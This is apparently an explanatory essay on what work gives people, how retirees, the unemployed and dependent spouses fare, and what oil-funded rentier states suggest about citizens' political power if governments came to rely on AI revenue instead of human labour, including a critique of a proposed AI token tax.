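Other activities can replace some of what work provides. Older people who volunteer for just one hour a week report better wellbeing, and volunteering for more than two hours adds little. This is probably partly because healthy, sociable people are more likely to volunteer. Retirees' sense of purpose falls slightly on average, but it often rises among those who leave physically hard jobs where they had little say.

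### Living on a partner's income

Lucia Ciciolla and colleagues found that mothers' wellbeing depended less on whether they had a job than on whether they had the arrangement they wanted. Mothers who stayed at home but wished to work did worst, even compared with mothers who worked because they needed the money and would rather have been at home.

Financial dependence on a partner mainly causes trouble when someone wants to leave. Liana Sayer and colleagues found that having a job made women more likely to leave an unhappy marriage but did not make satisfied wives more likely to divorce. Some women may have taken a job because they already planned to leave, which would produce the same pattern. But if the effect is real, a survey of contented wives would not have shown how dependent they were.

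Leaving also costs women more. I-Fen Lin and Susan Brown found that after a divorce past age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%. Many of these women worked less while they raised children and never caught up in pay. Like the accounting partners with their thirty days' notice, they are formally free to leave, but doing so has become very expensive.

### Whether choice makes the difference

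Chan and colleagues attribute the contrast between retirees and the unemployed to three factors. The first is choice, since most retirees, unlike the unemployed, decided to stop working. The second is whether people find substitutes for what work provides besides pay, such as structured time, status and a shared purpose. The third is the social setting, including benefits and how strongly others expect everyone to have a job.

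The argument that retirees do better when they choose to stop working rests largely on comparisons with the 20% to 30% who say they had to stop. That group reports worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees. But bad health is one of the main reasons people have to stop, so voluntary retirees may simply have been better off to begin with. Suppose that healthy retirees rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and unhealthy ones at 6, and that choice has no effect. If 80% of voluntary retirees are healthy but only 30% of the others are, the average ratings are 7.6 and 6.6, a one-point gap that comes entirely from health.

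Several studies adjust for health, income and type of job and still find a gap. But adjustment removes only the differences that researchers measured, and a questionnaire can miss much about someone's health. Unhappy people may also be more likely to remember their retirement as something they didn't choose. The same problem affects the study of mothers, because a mother who is depressed for other reasons may wish for whichever life she does not have.

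Plant closures provide better evidence that losing a job against one's will does harm. They do not show that having a choice would have prevented the harm, because the workers also lost income, status and routine. To isolate the effect of choice, researchers would need to compare people who chose to stop working with people who were forced to, where both groups had the same health, money and opportunities. An employer that has to cut staff could come close by making a generous retirement package for everyone over 60 compulsory at randomly chosen sites and optional at the rest, then comparing the two groups, but few employers would agree to this.

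Choice does not seem to be the whole explanation. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and officially became pensioners, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Becoming pensioners did not change the fact that they had not chosen to lose their jobs. The most likely explanation is that nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. Relief at no longer having to apply for jobs and face rejection may also have helped.

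Expectations also depend on what other people are doing. In Britain, Andrew Clark and colleagues found that unemployment hurts people less if their partner, others in their household or many people of their own sex in the region are also out of work. Mass unemployment can still do harm, however. The Danish study found that job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high.

If choice matters most, people in a society without jobs could resemble today's unemployed, since none of them could choose to work. If expectations matter most, they could resemble pensioners, since nobody would look down on them for not working. Few people worked in Marienthal or the refugee camps, and many were miserable. This is some evidence against the view that only expectations matter, but the villagers were very poor and the refugees had fled for their lives. Nobody has studied a population where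 most people had no job but did have a secure, comfortable income.

Both explanations imply that automating some jobs quickly and leaving the rest would be worst. People would lose their jobs without choosing to, and they would live among neighbours who still expected everyone to work.

### What changes when nobody's work is needed

The evidence gives some reason to think that people could live well without paid jobs if they had enough money, felt accepted and had something useful to do for a few hours a week. But the groups in these studies all rely on other people's work. A pensioner's income comes from taxes on current workers or from savings invested in the firms that employ those workers, and a lottery winner can buy bread only because somebody bakes it. If machines did all this work, there might be even more to share, but people would have a different kind of claim to it.

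A 40-year-old who votes to cut pensions is also voting to cut her own, so workers have a selfish reason to protect people who no longer produce anything. Pensioners can also say that they earned their pensions by working, which probably helps explain why others respect them and why they feel comfortable with their position. Someone who had never worked, in a society where nobody would work again, could not rely on workers' self-interest or on her own past work. Her claim to an income would rest on law and on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

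Useful activities might also be harder to find. Chan and colleagues note that volunteers benefit more when they feel that others appreciate their help. A retired accountant who does the books for a local charity can feel needed because the charity would otherwise have to pay somebody. If an AI agent could do the books better for almost nothing, she might suspect that the charity was keeping her on as a favour. Visiting a lonely neighbour would probably keep its value for longer, since part of the point is human company.

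Finally, many people who live without work today could go back to it. A bored retiree can take a part-time job, and a lottery winner who loses the money can look for work. An unhappy wife can try to earn her own living, even if she ends up much poorer. In a society where nobody would pay for human work, everyone would lose that option at the same time, including those who were content not to use it.

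## States that do not need their people's work

Rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil, already support citizens whose work they mostly do not need. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses these states to illustrate what could happen to democracy if governments came to depend on tax revenue from AI.

### How oil money could weaken people's say

Kuwait's rulers once depended on the merchants who owned its pearling fleet. When the ruler raised taxes around 1910, several leading merchants moved to Bahrain in protest, and he had to give way to get them back. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) cites Jill Crystal's finding that the later discovery of oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants.

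Ross describes several ways oil could have this effect elsewhere. A government that sells oil can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends their money, and they cannot put pressure on it by refusing to pay. It can hand out jobs and subsidies, which people risk losing if they complain. It can prevent independent unions and business associations from forming, and afford a larger army and secret police. Oil can also make a country rich without giving many people the education and specialised jobs that increased workers' bargaining power in other countries.

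The theory therefore predicts that citizens may live well and still have little say in government. It draws on English and French history, in which parliaments gained power because kings needed taxes. The Middle East specialist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, doubts that this applies to the region, where heavy taxes have caused revolts but not pressure for democracy.

### What the statistics show

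Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and compared the score with fuel exports as a share of the country's economy five years earlier. He adjusted for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries and the country's earlier score. Relying on fuel exports as heavily as Kuwait or Angola was associated with a democracy score about 1.5 points lower. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to private owners.

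Ross found less support for the proposed mechanisms. If oil weakens democracy because oil states tax their people less, accounting for taxes should shrink the estimated effect of oil. It shrank by 17%. Government consumption accounted for about 7% and military spending for 6%. Either most of the effect has other causes, or these measures are too crude to capture it.

Oil states may also differ from others in ways that Ross did not measure. A fixed-effects model removes lasting differences by comparing each country only with itself at other times. Ross reports in a footnote that oil had no significant effect in such a model. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) extended this approach with records going back to 1800 and found no evidence that oil and minerals hold back democracy. They thought that at most eight of 53 states that relied on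 natural resources might have suffered politically.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times if only larger producers are counted. The difference remained in fixed-effects models. Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo drew conclusions from the 53 states without comparing them with states that lacked resources. Oil states had become somewhat more democratic, but by less than other states had.

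The timing fits the theory that oil harms democracy by giving rulers money. Foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry, so the harm should begin at about that point. But Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) raises the alternative possibility that dictators without oil lost foreign support when the Cold War ended, while those with oil could manage without it.

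*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic, though this count exaggerates the effect of oil because democracy was spreading in much of the world for most of this period. Compared with the general trend among these countries, democracy scores rose about nine percentage points within 15 years. Government revenue fell soon after the peak and pro-democracy protests became more common, as the theory predicts. However, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

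The results also depend heavily on the Middle East. When Ross allowed for the Arabian Peninsula being different, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60%. Smith and Waldner (2021) argue that particular events in the Middle East and North Africa explain what researchers have mistaken for a worldwide pattern. In a related article, summarised by the University of Virginia, they suggest that survivorship bias affects the Arabian data. If oil made a small monarchy more likely to survive as a separate country, similar monarchies without oil would be missing from the data because larger neighbours had absorbed them. Oil would then appear to cause monarchy even if it did not.

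*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries, by contrast, have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds serious threats to democracy in Guyana, which recently became a major oil producer, but attributes them mainly to ethnic division and winner-take-all elections.

The evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries, which found that giant oil discoveries made leaders more secure in office only where democracy was weak. In Ross's model, a find worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person is $800, but by only 0.16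 points if it is $8,000.

### The Gulf monarchies

The six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman and Bahrain) come closest to fitting the theory. Their oil and gas industries employ less than 3% of the region's workforce (Ahmed 2012, *Meeting the Employment Challenge in the GCC*). The governments have shared some of the income through free health care, cheap fuel and public jobs. Chan and colleagues report that in 2001 most of these states employed over 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, and the Emirates 90%. Across Arab countries, public employees say they are happier than private ones, which is unsurprising because their jobs have been safer and better paid, with lighter workloads.

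A citizen with such a job has little bargaining power. If every clerk in a ministry went on strike, licences would be late but the oil would still flow. But citizens can still frighten their rulers. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king had reason to fear his people's anger, and he promised about $130 billion for housing, jobs and benefits, even though he did not need most of the recipients' work.

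Political rights have lagged far behind living standards. Saudis have never elected a national parliament, and in none of the six countries can voters dismiss the head of government. Kuwait is a partial exception that the theory does not easily explain. Although it is among the countries most dependent on oil, it had an elected parliament that regularly questioned ministers and blocked laws. But in 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years.

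These states need workers but hire most of them from abroad. *Employment and Unemployment in the GCC* (2012) counts five foreign workers for every citizen in Oman's private sector, nine in Saudi Arabia's and 44 in Kuwait's. Foreign workers cannot vote, and their right to stay has usually depended on an employer, so they have much less influence than citizens would have in the same jobs.

The arrangement became expensive as populations grew. Fasano-Filho and Goyal (2004), in *Emerging Strains in GCC Labor Markets*, warned that governments could no longer employ every citizen who wanted a job. Governments have tried to move citizens into private firms, often with quotas, but many young people preferred to wait for a government post, and some firms put citizens on the payroll without giving them real work. Winckler (2024), in *Numbers Increasing Dependency Decreasing*, concludes that efforts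 to replace foreign workers with citizens only partly succeeded, but that the policies helped rulers preserve the political system without using violence to enforce them. The number of citizens employed by Saudi firms rose from little more than 800,000 in the early 2010s to about 2.4 million by 2025, according to official figures.

Citizens had little protection when their governments cut subsidies after oil prices collapsed in 2014. Chan and colleagues report that governments often responded to protests with more repression. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, without giving taxpayers a vote. So far this supports Waterbury's doubt that taxes lead to representation, although democracy took more than a few years to improve in the countries with declining oil.

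### Norway, Alaska and Nauru

Norway adopted a constitution in 1814 and gave women the vote in 1913, long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. Its parliament taxes oil companies heavily and puts the proceeds in a fund. The government is meant to spend only the fund's expected return, now about 3% a year. Norwegians also pay high ordinary taxes. Fuel exports were 13% of Norway's economy in 1995, compared with 46% of Kuwait's. Norway shows that an established democracy can manage a large resource income, but its government has always needed its people's work.

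Alaska depended on oil more heavily. It became a US state in 1959, found its largest oil field in 1968 and abolished its income tax in 1980. For decades afterwards, oil provided most of the money its legislature could freely spend. Voters created a permanent fund in 1976, and since 1982 the state has used the fund's earnings to pay almost every resident a yearly dividend. In 1999, 83% of voters opposed letting the government spend some of those earnings on public services. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to it. The constitution protects the fund's capital, but the dividend depends on whom residents elect.

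Phosphate mining gave Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, one of the world's highest incomes per person in the 1970s. Nauruans paid no income tax, and foreign workers did much of the mining. The government saved part of the money but lost most of those savings through overspending and bad investments. By the early 2000s the phosphate had nearly run out, and mining had ruined most of the island's interior. Nauru came to rely on payments from Australia for holding asylum seekers, and in 2014 it introduced an income tax.

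The theory predicts that Nauruans would lose their votes, but they elected their parliament throughout. They did lose other ways to make a living, because few had learned another trade and little land was left to farm. Nauru may have lost its fund because voters who paid no tax watched the budget less carefully, but Alaskans paid no state income tax either and kept theirs. Bad management and the island's small size are at least as plausible explanations.

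### When rulers did need workers

If people lose influence when the state stops needing their work, they should have gained influence when it needed them more. In *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2018), the sociologist Adaner Usmani tests this with data on many countries since the nineteenth century. He measures workers' capacity to disrupt the economy by how many people work in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, where a strike can quickly stop other businesses. He finds that countries became more democratic where this capacity was greater, and less so where landlords were powerful.

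Counting industrial jobs is a better way to test whether workers' power leads to democracy than counting strikes, because democracies allow more strikes, so strikes could be either a cause or a result of democracy. But industrial countries also had more schools, larger cities and a bigger middle class, and the effects of these are hard to separate from those of workers' power. The historical examples are mixed too. Belgium's parliament extended the vote to all adult men during a general strike in 1893, but a strike for equal votes failed in 1902. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 through petitions and campaigning, without stopping production.

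People can also gain welfare benefits without gaining much political influence. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance and pensions partly to draw workers away from socialism, while his government banned socialist organisations. He needed workers' loyalty but tried to stop them from using their power to ask for more.

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that oil gives workers less power to disrupt a country's energy supply than coal did. Many miners and railway workers handled coal, and they could cut off the supply by striking together. Oil needs fewer workers and flows through pipelines.

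But even a small workforce can be powerful if nobody can replace it. In 1978 striking Iranian oil workers cut production from about six million barrels a day to 1.5 million, which helped to bring down the Shah. According to a historian quoted in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), foreign oil companies and Iranian elites had already treated attempts to form independent unions as a threat to national security. The technicians who keep data centres running could have similar power in an economy run by AI, but they would lose it if machines could do the repairs.

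### Taxing AI before governments stop needing people

*Position*, the March 2026 paper that proposes a tax on AI tokens, uses the example of rentier states to argue for acting early. According to the paper, these states have no incentive to look after their people. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil-rich countries where "most of their citizens live in abject poverty".

This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The World Bank classes both as high-income, and a United Nations commission estimated in the early 2020s that roughly one in seven Saudi citizens and one in ten Omanis were poor by national standards. Many foreign workers there are much poorer, but they are not citizens. The statement fits Venezuela better, where a university survey in 2021 put about three quarters of the people in extreme poverty. But Venezuela lived on oil for decades while it was a democracy and one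 of Latin America's richest countries. Its collapse followed mismanagement, falling oil prices and sanctions, so the lack of an incentive to care for citizens cannot be the whole explanation.

With the error corrected, the comparison supports a different warning. Saudi Arabia and Oman suggest that a state that does not need its people's work can keep them fairly comfortable while giving them little say in government. *Position* also calls Norway a rentier state, but its citizens have both wealth and a say.

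The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a household would pay it on a chatbot subscription but the accounting firm would pay nothing on its agent. Unlike the automation tax in the layoff model, it would not change the partners' incentive to replace their juniors. It would also raise little from people who live on government payments. If the state paid someone $1,000 a month and she spent $200 of it on AI services taxed at 10%, the state would get back only $20. The other $980 would have to come from other taxes, such as taxes on the owners of AI.

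Taxing tokens where people use them could let countries without AI companies of their own collect revenue from foreign providers' sales. But the companies' home governments may retaliate, as the United States threatened to do over European taxes on digital services. *Position* suggests that groups of countries act together. It also acknowledges that companies could avoid the tax by running models on their own computers.

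The paper suggests protecting innovation by phasing in the tax only once AI profits reach "transformative levels". Legislators could pass it early with this trigger, but a later government could repeal it before it raised any money. Still, the examples of Norway and Alaska support setting rules early, since both decided what to do with their oil money while their governments had to answer to voters. The examples also suggest that the rules for spending the money matter as much as the tax. Andersen and Ross found that oil became a political problem only after governments gained control of the revenue, so a token tax that gave rulers a large new income with no conditions could make matters worse.

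### Where oil and AI differ

The oil states are too reassuring a comparison because their rulers still rely on human workers and soldiers. Even migrants have some bargaining power through their home countries. In 2018, the Philippines stopped sending workers to Kuwait after an employer murdered a Filipina maid, and Kuwait signed an agreement that let domestic workers keep their passports and phones. A government with capable robots would not have to negotiate such an agreement to get the work done.

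Oil income also falls when wells run dry or prices drop, which seems to have given citizens of many countries a chance to demand more say. Income from AI might keep growing. Citizens of an oil state can still look for jobs in countries that need workers.

Other differences make the comparison too gloomy. An oil state has to pay foreign teachers and doctors at market rates, whereas AI could make schools and hospitals much cheaper to provide. A government can also seize oil fields more easily than software, which a company can copy to another country. The money from AI may therefore stay with companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. That would avoid the danger of a rich and independent ruler, but it would leave people dependent on companies they cannot vote out.

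Many of the countries where AI might replace workers are established democracies, which oil has rarely harmed. But most of the established democracies that found oil, such as Norway, still needed their people's work and taxes. The closest examples of democracies that largely did without their people's taxes are Alaska and Nauru. Alaska is subject to the US Constitution and its residents still pay federal taxes, while Nauru has a very small population.
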